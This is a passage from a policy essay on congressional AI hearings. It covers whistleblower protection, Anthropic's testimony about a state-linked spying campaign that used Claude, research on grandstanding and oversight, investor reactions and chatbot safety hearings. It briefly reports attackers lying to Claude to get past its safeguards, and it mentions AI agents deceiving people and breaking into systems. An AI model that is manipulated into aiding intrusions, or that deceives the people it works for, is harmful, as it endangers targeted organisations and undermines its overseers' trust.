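Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the June letter, testified at the September 2026 hearing. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Sayidali and colleagues explain that ordinary whistleblower laws would have done little for the signers, because those laws protect people who report illegal conduct, and the risks the signers feared weren't illegal.

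Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced a bill to fill that gap on 15 May 2025, eight months after the insiders' hearing. It had five co-sponsors from both parties, including Hawley. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would prohibit employers from punishing workers who report breaches of federal law involving AI, serious dangers that a company has failed to address, or security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI. Saunders' disclosure would fit the last category well. The hearing may have influenced the bill, but the open letter and the press coverage of OpenAI's exit agreements had made much the same case before the hearing.

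The bill has not advanced since. In summer 2026 PolicySoup's *S. 1792 (119th) Congressional Activities* still listed it at the committee stage, with no hearings or amendments. It is before the Senate's health, education and labour committee, whereas the insiders testified to a subcommittee of the Judiciary Committee, which Grassley chairs. Twenty-two groups wrote to the labour committee's chair, Bill Cassidy, in support of the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which is selective, showed only one AI bill enacted by 3 August, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 on intimate images shared without consent.

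Even if the bill passed, it might not protect some useful witnesses. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) find in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill could leave out evaluators whom a company hires to test its models, and employees who report violations of state AI law. Leaving out evaluators matters most for hearings, because they may be the only people outside a company who have seen its models misbehave.

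### Anthropic, December 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used the company's Claude model to automate much of a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. On 26 November the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify, basing its request on that report. Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025) noted that his appearance would be the first by an Anthropic executive before Congress about the campaign.

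Anthropic sent Logan Graham instead of its chief executive. Graham ran its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities. This probably helped the committee, because he knew more than most chief executives would about what Claude could do. Two subcommittees questioned him on 17 December, along with a Google vice president, the head of an encryption company and a cybersecurity investor. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026) prints the whole session, the written statements and the later correspondence, so readers can check which facts the questions brought out.

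Most of Graham's account repeated the November report. He said that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work, that the attackers had lied to the model about their purpose and that only a few of the intrusions had succeeded. Three details seem to have gone further, although Anthropic may have given some of them to journalists already:

- Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack.
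- By a preliminary estimate, Claude let one human operator do the work of a ten-person team.
- The operators kept Chinese office hours, with lunch breaks, and stopped for Chinese national holidays, which was part of the evidence for attributing the campaign to China.

All three were in the statement that Graham had prepared in advance. Anthropic had decided to disclose them before any member asked a question.

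#### What the questions added

The session lasted over two and a half hours, but the questions produced almost nothing new about the campaign. Seth Magaziner, a Democrat, asked why detection had taken two weeks, and Graham answered with points from his written statement. Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, asked whether a person or software had found the attack. The answer, also in the statement, was that software had raised an alert and people had investigated. Luttrell also asked whether the attackers might still be hidden inside the program, and Graham explained again that nobody had broken into Anthropic.

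Two Republicans did ask for facts that weren't in the statement. Josh Brecheen wanted to know which part of the Department of Homeland Security had worked with Anthropic, so that he could thank its staff. Dale Strong asked how much the department could see when criminals or spies misuse AI tools. Both questions concerned the committee's main job, overseeing that department. Graham could answer neither, though a colleague who dealt with the government might have been able to. He offered to follow up with Brecheen, but the printed record contains no reply.

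Members also never asked Graham the basic question of whether any of the campaign's targets were American. Magaziner called the campaign an attack "against our country", and Michael Coates, the investor, wrote that it had hit targets across the United States. Graham's statement described the targets as "foreign governments and global companies", and some of those companies may well have been American.

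Members could have made up for this with written questions. The record contains seven, all from one Democrat, James Walkinshaw, and none about the spying campaign. He asked Graham about keeping AI safe in an era of quantum computing, and Graham mostly restated recommendations from his testimony.

The hearing covered AI, quantum computing and cloud services, which partly explains why members' questions drifted to data centres, electricity supply, encryption and immigration. Brecheen said many of them felt "really unqualified" to discuss the subject. Andy Ogles, who chaired the session, ended by proposing a working group with industry, which Axios' *Congress wakes up to AI cyber threat* (2025) treated as the main next step. Members had paid attention to the incident, but the hearing was hardly a better way to learn about it than reading Anthropic's report.

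### Executives, former employees and outside experts

| Hearing | Apparently new facts | Opinions and forecasts | Already public |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | OpenAI had no plans to start training GPT-5 within six months | The government should license the most capable models | Altman held no equity directly |
| September 2024 | OpenAI engineers could have stolen GPT-4 | Human-level AI might be three years away | AI companies used agreements that discouraged criticism |
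| December 2025 | Time to detection, the ten-person estimate, the operators' working hours | The US should keep advanced chips from China | About 30 targets, 80–90% automation, few successes |

Three hearings are a small sample, and calling information "apparently new" is a judgement about what had already been published. Still, the pattern makes sense given what each kind of witness knows and wants.

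Executives and current staff have the most current information and can get more from colleagues. They also prepare with lawyers and have an incentive to disclose what makes the company look responsible. Anthropic's new details showed it detecting the attack quickly and attributing it carefully. That doesn't make them false, and Graham volunteered some unflattering facts, including that the attackers had got past Anthropic's safeguards. But a committee that relies on a company's prepared statement will get the facts the company has chosen.

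Former employees are the best source for what a company would rather keep quiet. But their knowledge stops on the day they leave, a serious limitation when companies replace their models every few months. Some also leave on bad terms, and a committee can't easily tell a grievance from a warning without documents. Current employees have more recent knowledge but more to lose. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that the case discourages others from speaking up because retaliation is hard to prove.

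Outside experts can speak most freely but usually know the least about a particular incident. Coates' apparent mistake about the targets is typical, since he had only Anthropic's published report to work from. Experts are more useful for noticing what a company's witness has avoided, as Marcus did with Altman. External evaluators such as METR can know more about an incident if they have seen internal data, but they see only what the developer agrees to show them. Users and their families can bring their own evidence, as parents did with their children's chatbot conversations at a Senate hearing in September 2025.

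Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You examined about 74,000 hearings in *How Are Politicians Informed?* They found that some kinds of witness supply much more analytical information than others, and that partisan considerations influence whom committees invite. Their later work, *Scientists in Congress*, uses records of 760,000 witnesses from 1961 to 2022 and transcripts from 1997 to 2018 to study how members treat experts. It finds that members of both parties grandstand more when they question witnesses from universities and think tanks, especially think tanks, and when the issue is polarised. Republicans grandstand more than Democrats and engage less with the analysis, particularly when the witness is a university scholar.

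Committees holding AI hearings often call researchers because the companies won't come or won't say much. But if members use a researcher mainly as an audience for their own views, inviting a better-informed one won't help much.

### The grandstanding objection

Critics say that members use their five minutes to make a speech or embarrass a witness, hoping a clip will reach voters, rather than to find things out. Good evidence shows that members do this and have a reason to, but grandstanding is a weaker explanation for why AI hearings produce so few facts.

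#### How to score a speech

In *When Do Politicians Grandstand?*, Ju Yeon Park scored more than a million statements by members at 12,820 House hearings from 1997 to 2016 for grandstanding. She counted a statement as grandstanding if it praised or denounced a person or institution, took a policy position on subjective grounds, or asked a question meant to embarrass or attack the witness. Statements at the other end of the scale described a situation objectively or asked for facts or an expert opinion.

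Park began with 3,000 sample paragraphs. She trained and tested 387 online workers and kept the 169 who got at least five of six test questions right. These workers compared pairs of paragraphs and picked the one that sounded more like grandstanding. Each paragraph appeared in 20 comparisons, for a total of 30,000. People agree more easily on which of two paragraphs sounds more like grandstanding than on a score out of 100 for each.

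A statistical model turned those choices into scores. If paragraphs *i* and *j* have grandstanding levels *aᵢ* and *aⱼ*, the probability that a worker picks *j* is

exp(*b*(*aⱼ* − *aᵢ*)) / (1 + exp(*b*(*aⱼ* − *aᵢ*)))

where *b* measures how reliable that worker is. With two equal paragraphs the probability is 50%. With a gap of 1 and a *b* of 1, it is about 73%. Park then trained software on the scored paragraphs and used it to rate every other statement on a scale from 0 to 100. On 300 paragraphs that she had held back, the software's scores had a correlation of 0.70 with the scores from human judgements, which is good but leaves plenty of individual mistakes.

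The grandstanding score is relative, so it can show that one member grandstands more than another but not what share of a hearing is grandstanding. A hostile question also counts as grandstanding whether or not the witness reveals something in reply. A senator who tried to embarrass Altman by asking why OpenAI had resumed its tests might get a high score even if the answer was valuable.

#### Who does it most

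Park found that members grandstand more when they have little power to make law. The same member's grandstanding score was about 0.6 points higher in the minority than in the majority when the president's party didn't control the House, and about 1.3 points higher when it did. These effects are modest, since a member's average score typically varied by about 4.3 points from one Congress to another.

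Committees made a larger difference. Ordinary members scored 2.5 points higher on the four most powerful House committees, where chairs introduce most of the important bills, than they did on their other committees. The gap was 2.1 points for committees dealing with foreign affairs and national security, where the president dominates policy. Chairs' statements scored more than four points below other members' once Park allowed for other factors. A committee chair is therefore more likely than a junior member of the minority to ask for facts.

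The December 2025 hearing broadly fits this pattern. Republicans held the House and the presidency, and Democrats made most of the partisan speeches. Ranking member Shri Thanedar opened by linking chip sales to China to a dinner at the president's Florida club, and spent much of his first round of questions on immigration. Yet Republicans learned little more about the spying campaign than Democrats did. They were polite and seemed curious, but often knew too little about the subject to press Graham for details.

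#### What voters reward

Park (2023), in *Electoral rewards for political grandstanding*, examined whether such speeches win members votes. She compared each member's results across terms, controlling for campaign spending, the quality of the challenger and the district's party leanings, among other things. A grandstanding score ten points higher was associated with a vote share about 0.7 percentage points higher at the next election, and a score 20 points higher with a vote share about 1.4 points higher. These estimates are imprecise, and the true figure for ten points could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.3.

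Few members change that much. In 72% of cases, a member's average moved by 4.3 points or less between terms, which would be associated with a difference of at most 0.3 percentage points in vote share. That could decide only a very close race. Roll Call's *It's an empty room and hardly anyone's watching* reports a larger figure from an earlier version of the research, an average gain of 6.6% for members whose scores rose by more than ten points. In the published paper, this is a simple average for a small group, without the adjustments behind the 0.7 estimate, so it is a poor guide to the effect of grandstanding itself.

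Park calls her findings correlational. She checked whether easy elections lead to grandstanding by looking at members' previous vote shares, and found no link. But something else may change along with grandstanding, such as a member campaigning harder everywhere. She told Roll Call that speeches in hearings are a good indicator of how much political messaging a member does elsewhere. Voters could be responding to the whole campaign without ever having seen a hearing.

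Success at lawmaking, by contrast, had no clear link to vote share. It was associated with larger contributions from political action committees, which did not give more to members who grandstanded. A member who asks an AI company a careful technical question may therefore gain little with voters, even if the answer improves a bill. The gain from grandstanding was also larger in hearings where many members spoke, as is likely when a famous chief executive testifies.

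#### Problems and solutions

Incident hearings have a further disadvantage. Lewallen, Park and Theriault compared hearings about a problem with hearings about a proposed solution, such as a bill, and hearings about how an existing policy was working. Problem hearings scored about 0.65 points higher than solution hearings and about 1.4 points higher than existing-policy hearings. With no text to discuss, members are freer to define the problem in a way that suits them.

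The differences are small on a scale of 100, and a committee shouldn't refuse to examine an accident because of them. Hearings on science and technology had the lowest average scores of any subject. Lewallen and colleagues suspect this may be changing, and cite a January 2024 Senate hearing at which Lindsey Graham told Meta's Mark Zuckerberg that he had blood on his hands. The studies' transcripts end in 2016, or in 2018 for the work on expert witnesses, years before Altman first testified. The studies show what members gain from making speeches, but nobody appears to have used this method to measure how much speechmaking there is at AI hearings.

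### Committee staff

Members who want facts from a hearing still need staff to tell them what to ask. *How partisan and policy dynamics shape congressional oversight in the post-Trump era* (Reynolds and Maehr, 2023) reviews research finding that committees tend to hold more oversight hearings when different parties control Congress and the White House, but that this difference disappears for committees with few staff. Even members who want to embarrass the other party need staff with time to do the work.

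Witness counts suggest that more aggressive oversight can bring in fewer of the people who know the facts. In 2019 and 2020, when Democrats ran the House under President Trump, federal agencies supplied 43% of the witnesses at hearings on the executive branch. Under President Biden the figure rose to 51%, although the House held fewer such hearings. Some officials in the Trump years refused to come, and a committee that mainly wants to criticise an agency may not want its officials there.

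These figures cover federal agencies but not hearings on private companies. The problem is probably worse with AI developers. Committees get to know an agency's programmes and people by overseeing it year after year, but few have had time to learn as much about a frontier developer. Congress also cut its own expertise in 1995, when the House reduced its committee staff by about a third and Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on science.

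Staffing may explain more of the December 2025 session than grandstanding does. If staff had compared Graham's statement with the November report line by line, members could have skipped what was already known. Staff could also have caught the confusion over American targets. This is ordinary work, but it takes time, and the committee sent its invitations only three weeks before the hearing.

### What defenders of hearings reply

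Defenders of hearings can accept most of this evidence but argue that it measures the wrong thing. Staff do most of the fact-finding before the hearing, through documents, interviews and private briefings. On this view, a hearing with no surprises may be a sign of good preparation.

AI companies say more in private. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave the House Homeland Security Committee a closed briefing, and Logan Graham helped to lead another for House members, according to CyberScoop. A person who attended said members had asked whether the government was using Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable models, and what role the federal cybersecurity agency had. Those questions are closer to what Brecheen and Strong had wanted to know in December. The cybersecurity subcommittee's public hearing on 4 June had a more general subject, the "AI security landscape", and its witnesses included a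 Google executive and the head of an industry association (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*).

If members learned something new at the briefings, Congress gained information even though the public didn't. But outsiders can't check whether members did, and the companies know this. This argument also depends on staff finishing their work before the hearing, and Hawley held his 2026 hearing before OpenAI's answers were due.

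The other reply is that publicity is one purpose of a hearing. Reynolds and Maehr note that confrontational hearings can frame an issue and draw attention to it, and that more members attend them. Attention can have practical effects. Press coverage, not a law, made OpenAI back down over Kokotajlo's equity. A senator who would not read a security report may listen to its author for an hour, and an employee who sees former colleagues treated with respect may decide to come forward.

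These benefits come mostly from spreading information that someone has already found. A committee can defend the May 2023 hearing more easily as a public introduction to AI policy than as an investigation of OpenAI.

### When the subject is training or evaluation

Both replies work best for the kind of inquiry Congress knows well, in which people made a decision, wrote about it and can explain it. Investigators can apply the same methods to some AI questions. For example, they could largely determine why OpenAI resumed its tests in July 2026 from managers' messages and testimony.

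To learn whether Claude was unusually easy to misuse in 2025, a committee would need to know which tests Anthropic ran before release, how hard its staff tried to make the model misbehave, and what result would have stopped the launch. These details matter because a model can pass a weak test and still be easy to misuse. A questioner who hasn't worked on such tests may not know which result to ask for, and a company can answer every question truthfully without mentioning that it never ran a particular test.

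Graham said in his written statement that two years earlier models had failed at most basic hacking tasks, and that by 2025 they were beating people in some competitions. He also said that a centre in the Commerce Department tested Claude models before release under a voluntary agreement. No member followed up by asking what those tests had shown about the model the spies used, or whether the results had led Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards. The answers might have been too sensitive for a public session, but the committee could have asked for them in private.

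Staff interviews can't settle everything either. Developers often can't fully explain why a model behaved as it did, so even a cooperative engineer may only be able to offer a theory. Testing that theory requires running the model again, with access to its internal records and people who know how to read them. Congressional committees don't normally do this work, so they depend on the developer or on evaluators the developer has given access. The pending whistleblower bill may not protect those evaluators if they tell Congress something the developer wanted to keep private.

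## Whether hearings change what companies do

Even a hearing that reveals nothing new could change a company's conduct if it makes carrying on as before riskier. The company might add safeguards to avoid a new law, damage to its reputation or a fall in its share price.

This argument holds only if the company believes that the punishment is reasonably likely and that changing its conduct would make it less likely. Suppose a safeguard would cost $50 million and a new law would cost the company $1 billion. The safeguard pays for itself if it lowers the chance of the law by more than five percentage points. If Congress is going to pass the law anyway, or is never going to pass it, the safeguard has no legislative benefit for the company.

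### Whether the threat is credible

Feinstein (2018) argues in *Congress in the Administrative State* that hearings get much of their force from the chance that Congress will act if the criticised party ignores the committee. An agency that expects the full chamber to disagree with the committee has little to fear.

Committees seem to take this into account. Feinstein used voting records to compare the chairs of House subcommittees with the typical member of the majority party. A hearing on a given problem was 10.6% more likely when the chair was relatively close to that member (at the 75th percentile) than when the chair was far apart (at the 25th).

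Josh Hawley's hearing of September 2026 had little of this backing. Two weeks earlier, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) had described consensus as elusive and President Trump as still opposed to regulation. OpenAI could reasonably have judged that Congress was unlikely to pass Hawley's liability bill that year. When explaining Altman's absence, the company also said it wanted federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". If it meant this, a moderate safety law would not have worried it much, though a law that made it pay for its agents' break-ins might have.

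### How government agencies respond

The best evidence on whether hearings change behaviour comes from federal agencies. This evidence is hard to collect because committees don't choose their subjects at random.

Feinstein gives an example from road safety. After Firestone tyre failures killed more than 100 people, Congress ordered the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration in 2000 to build a system for collecting data on defects. At a hearing in February 2002, a House subcommittee criticised the agency for its slow progress. The agency finished the first phase about nine months later. Members also complained at that hearing about an overdue rule on tyre-pressure warnings, but the agency still hadn't completed it more than two and a half years later. Meanwhile, it dealt with inconsistent decisions about recalls, which members had not raised.

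The data system alone doesn't show that the hearing worked, because the agency might have finished the system anyway, just as it improved its recall decisions. Committees may also pick problems that are already in the news, which agencies have other reasons to fix, or problems that nothing would fix quickly.

#### Problems that come back

To get around this, Feinstein collected 14,431 criticisms of federal agencies from 1991 to 2012. They came from inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office (Congress's auditor) and the editorial pages of the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal. He called each one an "infraction", although many concerned poor management rather than illegal conduct. He then recorded whether Congress held a hearing on the subject within a year, and whether the same kind of criticism of the same agency reappeared in the year after that.

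He paired each of the 5,202 infractions that led to a hearing with one that did not, from the same subject area and the same two-year Congress. He matched each pair as closely as possible on about eight other characteristics, including press attention, the type of agency, and how far the agency, the committee and the chamber differed politically.

Problems recurred in 40.9% of cases without a hearing and 33.3% of cases with one. The rate with a hearing was 7.6 percentage points lower, a relative difference of about 18.5%.

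Matching can only remove differences that the researcher has measured. Feinstein acknowledges that he could not measure how much a problem mattered to donors or interest groups, who might press for both a hearing and a remedy. He also tracks renewed criticism, which isn't quite the same as continued misconduct. An editorial writer might drop a subject after a hearing because it felt like old news. Feinstein assumes that attention fades at the same rate whether or not there is a hearing, and that may be wrong.

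The estimated reduction was 14.6% for the most politically prominent kinds of infraction, but the data were also consistent with no effect. This result is relevant to AI incidents, which reach committees largely because they are prominent.

#### Payments that agencies should not have made

*Efficacy of Congressional Oversight* (Ban and Hill, 2025) examines a single problem that can be measured in dollars, improper payments. These are payments that an agency made in the wrong amount or should not have made at all, such as unemployment benefits paid to a fraudster. They totaled $247 billion in fiscal year 2022. Members of both parties want fewer improper payments, so the parties agree on what counts as success.

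Ban and Hill compared agencies whose officials had testified about improper payments with agencies whose officials had not, using data from 2000 to 2021. Their main model was:

*improper payment rate* = *agency effect* + *year effect* + *β* × *hearing this year* + *γ* × *years since last hearing* + *error*

The agency effect accounts for lasting differences between agencies, such as the tax authority's difficulty in checking claims for a particular credit. The year effect accounts for anything that affects every agency at once, such as a new statute or a recession. *β* measures the change in the rate in the year of the hearing, and *γ* measures how much the rate changes with each year after it. *γ* is the most important number because new software and staff training take time.

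The improper payment rate fell by about 0.1 percentage points a year for agencies and 0.17 points for individual programmes. That is between a tenth and a sixth of the 1% annual fall in a programme's rate that the White House budget office has treated as a success. Ban and Hill calculate that an improvement of 0.2 points would reduce one federal highway programme's improper payments from $697 million, the 2021 total, to roughly $598 million. Across the programmes that had to audit their payments, the average rate rose from 4.0% in 2005 to 5.9% in 2021, despite dozens of hearings and several new laws.

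This method could also mislead if committees summoned agencies just as their payment problems peaked, because the later decline might have happened without a hearing. Ban and Hill looked for unusual trends before hearings and tried to predict hearings from earlier changes in the rate, but found no relationship. The delay in auditing also reduces this concern, because Congress usually learns about last year's payments, and the agency may have changed its procedures since.

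The size of the effect is less certain than the headline figure suggests. When Ban and Hill assumed a single lasting drop after a hearing instead of a gradual decline, they estimated the drop at 1.5 percentage points, which is large compared with the average rate of 5.9%. A newer statistical method, designed for agencies that testify in different years, gave very imprecise results and no sign of a substantial effect. Longer hearings and hearings with more agency witnesses did not clearly work better.

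#### Why the two results differ

Feinstein's 18.5% reduction sounds much more encouraging partly because it is relative to the original rate of recurrence, whereas Ban and Hill's 0.1 and 0.17 are percentage points per year. If a programme with a 5.9% rate improved by 0.17 points a year for five years, its rate would fall by 0.85 points, or about 14% of the original rate. Nobody knows whether the improvement would last that long, but if it did, the two results would be fairly similar.

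The problems also differ. An agency can fix some of Feinstein's infractions with one decision, such as replacing an official or publishing an overdue rule. Improper payments come from old computer systems, missing paperwork and fraud by outsiders, and an official who wants to reduce them may not know how. Ban and Hill also think hearings work because agencies learn from them what to prioritise. Agencies had heard about improper payments for two decades, so they learned little from another hearing.

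The same distinction probably applies to AI companies. A developer could quickly turn a monitoring system back on if staff had switched it off during tests, but it could not stop its agents from deceiving people just by deciding to, because researchers don't yet have a reliable way to prevent deception.

### What carries over to a private developer

Unlike agencies, AI developers don't depend on Congress for their money and powers. If an official ignores a committee, Congress may cut the agency's next budget, whereas OpenAI's managers have investors and customers to satisfy. It would be a mistake, then, to expect a hearing to make AI incidents 18.5% less likely to recur.

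However, companies might respond more strongly than agencies do. Unlike the highway safety agency, a company can lose customers to a competitor after an embarrassing week. It can also change a product in days, without the formal steps an agency must take to change a rule. Executives care about their reputations, and Feinstein, who leaves open how hearings work, suggests that public embarrassment may be enough to influence officials who care about theirs.

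Ban and Hill found that programmes' reported rates of improper payments appeared to rise in the year their agencies testified, probably because officials started looking harder. An AI developer that took a hearing seriously might likewise report more incidents in the following months. Anthropic's belated discovery of its own intrusions suggests that a low count can mean nobody has looked.

### What investors make of testimony

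If hearings frighten companies through their share prices, investors should sell when an executive testifies. Studies of this question disagree.

*A source of new information?*, a University of Texas paper, examined 99 listed companies whose representatives testified at 117 hearings on business regulation between 2000 and 2005. It is an event study, a method that compares a share's return around an event with the return that would normally be expected. In its simplest form, the unexplained part is:

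*abnormal return* = *actual return* − (*a* + *b* × *market return*)

where *a* and *b* describe how the share usually moves with the market. If a share normally follows the market exactly and falls by 2% on a day when the market falls by 1%, its abnormal return is −1%.

Testimony lowered companies' stock returns on average, and the effect was largest for politically sensitive companies and for Senate hearings. With all the significant conditions combined, the loss was 1.6%, which the paper calls an upper bound. That is half a standard deviation of the companies' daily returns, so their shares often moved at least that much on an ordinary day.

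The University of Arkansas' *How Investors React to Congressional Testimony* (2019) describes a study by Jason Ridge, a management researcher, and his colleagues of 622 appearances by representatives of Fortune 500 companies between 2004 and 2014. Investors responded favourably, especially when the witness was a senior executive who testified at length. The gain was larger when the company faced a high risk of regulation and when members of Congress were hostile. Ridge and his colleagues suggest that hostility makes investors look more closely at the company, and that this often reassures them it can withstand the pressure.

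#### How both could be right

The samples overlap only in 2004 and 2005. The earlier one includes only hearings on business regulation and covers the years around Enron's collapse, when investors had good reason to worry about what a hearing on business might uncover or lead to. Ridge and his colleagues studied very large companies, which can more easily afford to comply with a new rule and may even gain if it burdens smaller rivals.

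Companies also come to hearings for different reasons. Many want to testify because it gives them a chance to influence a bill. The University of Arkansas' *Companies Benefit From Giving Congressional Testimony, Study Finds* describes these appearances as highly coveted, and Ridge advises companies to publicise them in advance. Others come because a committee summons their chief executive after an accident. A sample would tend to show gains if it included more of the coveted appearances, and losses if it included more of the summonses.

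Investors usually know about a hearing beforehand, so the share price may already have fallen when the committee announced it or when the accident happened. If the executive then testifies without disaster, the shares can rise, and an event study of the hearing alone would show a gain even though the whole affair has cost the company money.

Neither study examined whether companies behaved differently after the hearings. But if investors often welcome testimony, even before hostile members, hearings can't reliably discipline a company through its share price.

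#### An illustration with Anthropic

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the day, according to the Associated Press. A fall of 1.6% would be:

0.016 × $1.75 trillion = $28 billion

A loss that size would probably exceed the cost of almost any safeguard a committee might ask for. But it is only an illustration. The 1.6% is an upper bound from a small group of companies more than 20 years ago, none of which was a frontier developer, and Ridge's results suggest a gain instead. Anthropic's shares rose by 17% on their first day, about ten times as much as this hypothetical loss, so the effect of a hearing would be hard to distinguish from the usual movements. The $28 billion would also be a paper loss for shareholders, who might recover it within a week, and the company itself would pay nothing.

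### The chatbot hearing of September 2025

The clearest case of AI companies changing their products around the time of a hearing concerns children. On 16 September 2025, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Hawley heard from three parents, a digital safety advocate and a mental health professional. *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2025), the official record, contains the parents' accounts.

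Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. A mother who testified as Jane Doe said the same service had encouraged her teenage son to harm himself and had turned him against his family. He was living in a residential treatment centre when she testified. O'Brien (2025) reported in *ChatGPT went from homework helper to confidant to ‘suicide coach’* that Matthew Raine and his wife, who had lost their 16-year-old son, were suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him in planning his suicide.

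Hawley said he had invited the companies and had personally asked Mark Zuckerberg of Meta to come or send someone. No one from the companies came. Hawley exaggerated when he told the audience that the companies were doing "Nothing. Not a thing" about the harm. OpenAI and Character.AI had already announced changes, though the parents had good reason to think them late and inadequate.

#### What the companies changed, and when

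| Date | Pressure on the companies | What OpenAI or Character.AI did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | Character.AI announces new protections for minors and a pop-up directing users to a suicide helpline |
| 26 August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI | OpenAI says its safeguards can weaken in long conversations and promises parental controls |
| 2 September 2025 | – | OpenAI says the controls will arrive within a month |
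| 11 September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission demands information from seven chatbot companies, including both | – |
| 16 September 2025 | The hearing; another family sues Character.AI | OpenAI announces a plan to estimate users' ages and treat likely minors differently |
| 29 September 2025 | – | OpenAI launches parental controls |
| 13 October 2025 | California enacts a law on companion chatbots | – |
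| 28–29 October 2025 | Senators introduce the GUARD Act | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November |
| January 2026 | – | OpenAI begins using age estimates in ChatGPT |

OpenAI released parental controls 13 days after the hearing, but it had promised them three weeks before the hearing, on the day the Raines sued, and had then set a deadline that it met. The hearing can't have caused the decision to add the controls unless OpenAI already expected a hearing in August.

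The plan to estimate users' ages is a better candidate for a change prompted by the hearing, since OpenAI announced it the same day. Such a system takes longer than a day to design, so the hearing more likely affected when OpenAI announced the plan than whether it did. Announcing it before the hearing also let the company respond to its critics without sending anyone to testify.

Character.AI made the most drastic change, closing its main feature to minors. It did so six weeks after the hearing and one day after Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would have required it to do much the same. The company must have been considering the decision for longer than a day, but it may well have known the bill was coming. It cited news reports and questions from regulators in its announcement.

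#### The pressure from lawsuits

Lawsuits could already move these companies to act without help from Congress. Character.AI announced its October 2024 protections when Garcia sued, almost a year before she testified. By the time of the hearing, several families had sued chatbot developers. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that another couple sued Character.AI the day of the hearing over the suicide of their 13-year-old. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle her case and several others.

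A lawsuit threatens a company with damages whether or not Congress agrees on a bill. It can also force the company to hand over evidence. Garcia testified that she learned through her case of other things her son wrote shortly before he died. Senator Dick Durbin, the subcommittee's ranking member and a former trial lawyer, was working on his product-liability bill at the time. He said of companies that giving victims their day in court "gets their attention in a hurry".

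Some families can't easily take their case to court, however. Doe testified that Character.AI had forced her case into private arbitration, citing a contract her son had supposedly accepted at 15 that capped the company's liability at $100. She said the company then refused to take part in the arbitration. The hearing let her tell the public about a dispute the company was trying to keep private.

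#### The GUARD Act

The bill that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced on 28 October 2025 would ban companies from offering AI companions to minors and would require them to check users' ages. Chatbots would have to disclose that they are not human and have no professional credentials. Criminal offences for companies would include knowingly or recklessly giving minors access to chatbots that engage in sexually explicit conduct, according to Senator Blumenthal's office. Senator Hawley's office also lists soliciting minors to harm themselves or commit violence.

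The Senate Judiciary Committee voted 22–0 for the GUARD Act in April 2026, and eWeek's *Senate Panel Votes 22-0 to Restrict AI Chatbots for Children* connected the vote with the testimony of Raine and Garcia. The committee sent an amended version to the full Senate on 11 May to await a vote, according to *GUARD Act* on wtfvote.us, an unofficial tracker. There is no sign that the Senate has voted on it since. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January unless it becomes law first.

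Senators have divided their support among several bills. While the committee worked on the GUARD Act, Amy Klobuchar said she was "dismayed" that the Senate had not put together a package on AI and online exploitation, according to K-12 Dive, an education news site. In August the Commerce Committee approved the CHATBOT Act and the Youth AI Privacy Act, according to its *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. It also approved the broader Kids Online Safety Act. Hagen (2026) noted in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* that senators would still have to work out their differences with the House. The House had passed its own package on children's online safety on 29 June, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026).

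#### How much credit the hearing deserves

The hearing deserves almost no credit for OpenAI's parental controls and perhaps some for the timing of the company's announcement about ages. It more likely contributed to Character.AI's decision, because it gave the parents a national audience and helped build support for a bill aimed at the company's business. But nobody outside Character.AI can say how much it contributed. Within about two months, the company also faced pressure from lawsuits, the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry, California's law and the press, and it might have made the same decision without the hearing.

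The day after the hearing, OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI told NPR that they were redesigning their chatbots to make them safer, according to *Their teenage sons died by suicide* (NPR, 2025). Those statements don't show whether the hearing changed what the companies did, because they had an obvious reason to say this that day, and OpenAI at least was describing work it had begun earlier.

Still, the case fits the idea that a hearing works best when the threat behind it is credible. Durbin pointed out at the hearing that protecting children online was one of the few issues on which the committee's most conservative and most liberal members had voted together. That gave companies reason to take a new bill seriously. Hawley could not give the same warning a year later, when most Republicans on his other subcommittee were more worried about China than about rogue agents.

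The changes are also harder to reverse than most voluntary promises. California, Washington and Oregon have all passed laws on companion chatbots. K-12 Dive reports that Washington's law requires reasonable measures against sexually explicit content and prolonged emotional relationships with minors. If Character.AI reopened its chats to teenagers, it would have to contend with those state laws and more lawsuits, even if the GUARD Act lapses in January.

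## Whether hearings lead to laws

The claim that hearings lead to laws can mean that a law followed a hearing, that the hearing shaped the law's content, or that Congress would not have passed the law without the hearing. Defenders of hearings often show that a law followed and then assume the other two claims.

When a law follows a hearing, the timing is only weak evidence that the hearing led to it, because Congress holds hundreds of oversight hearings a year and almost any statute comes after one on a related subject.

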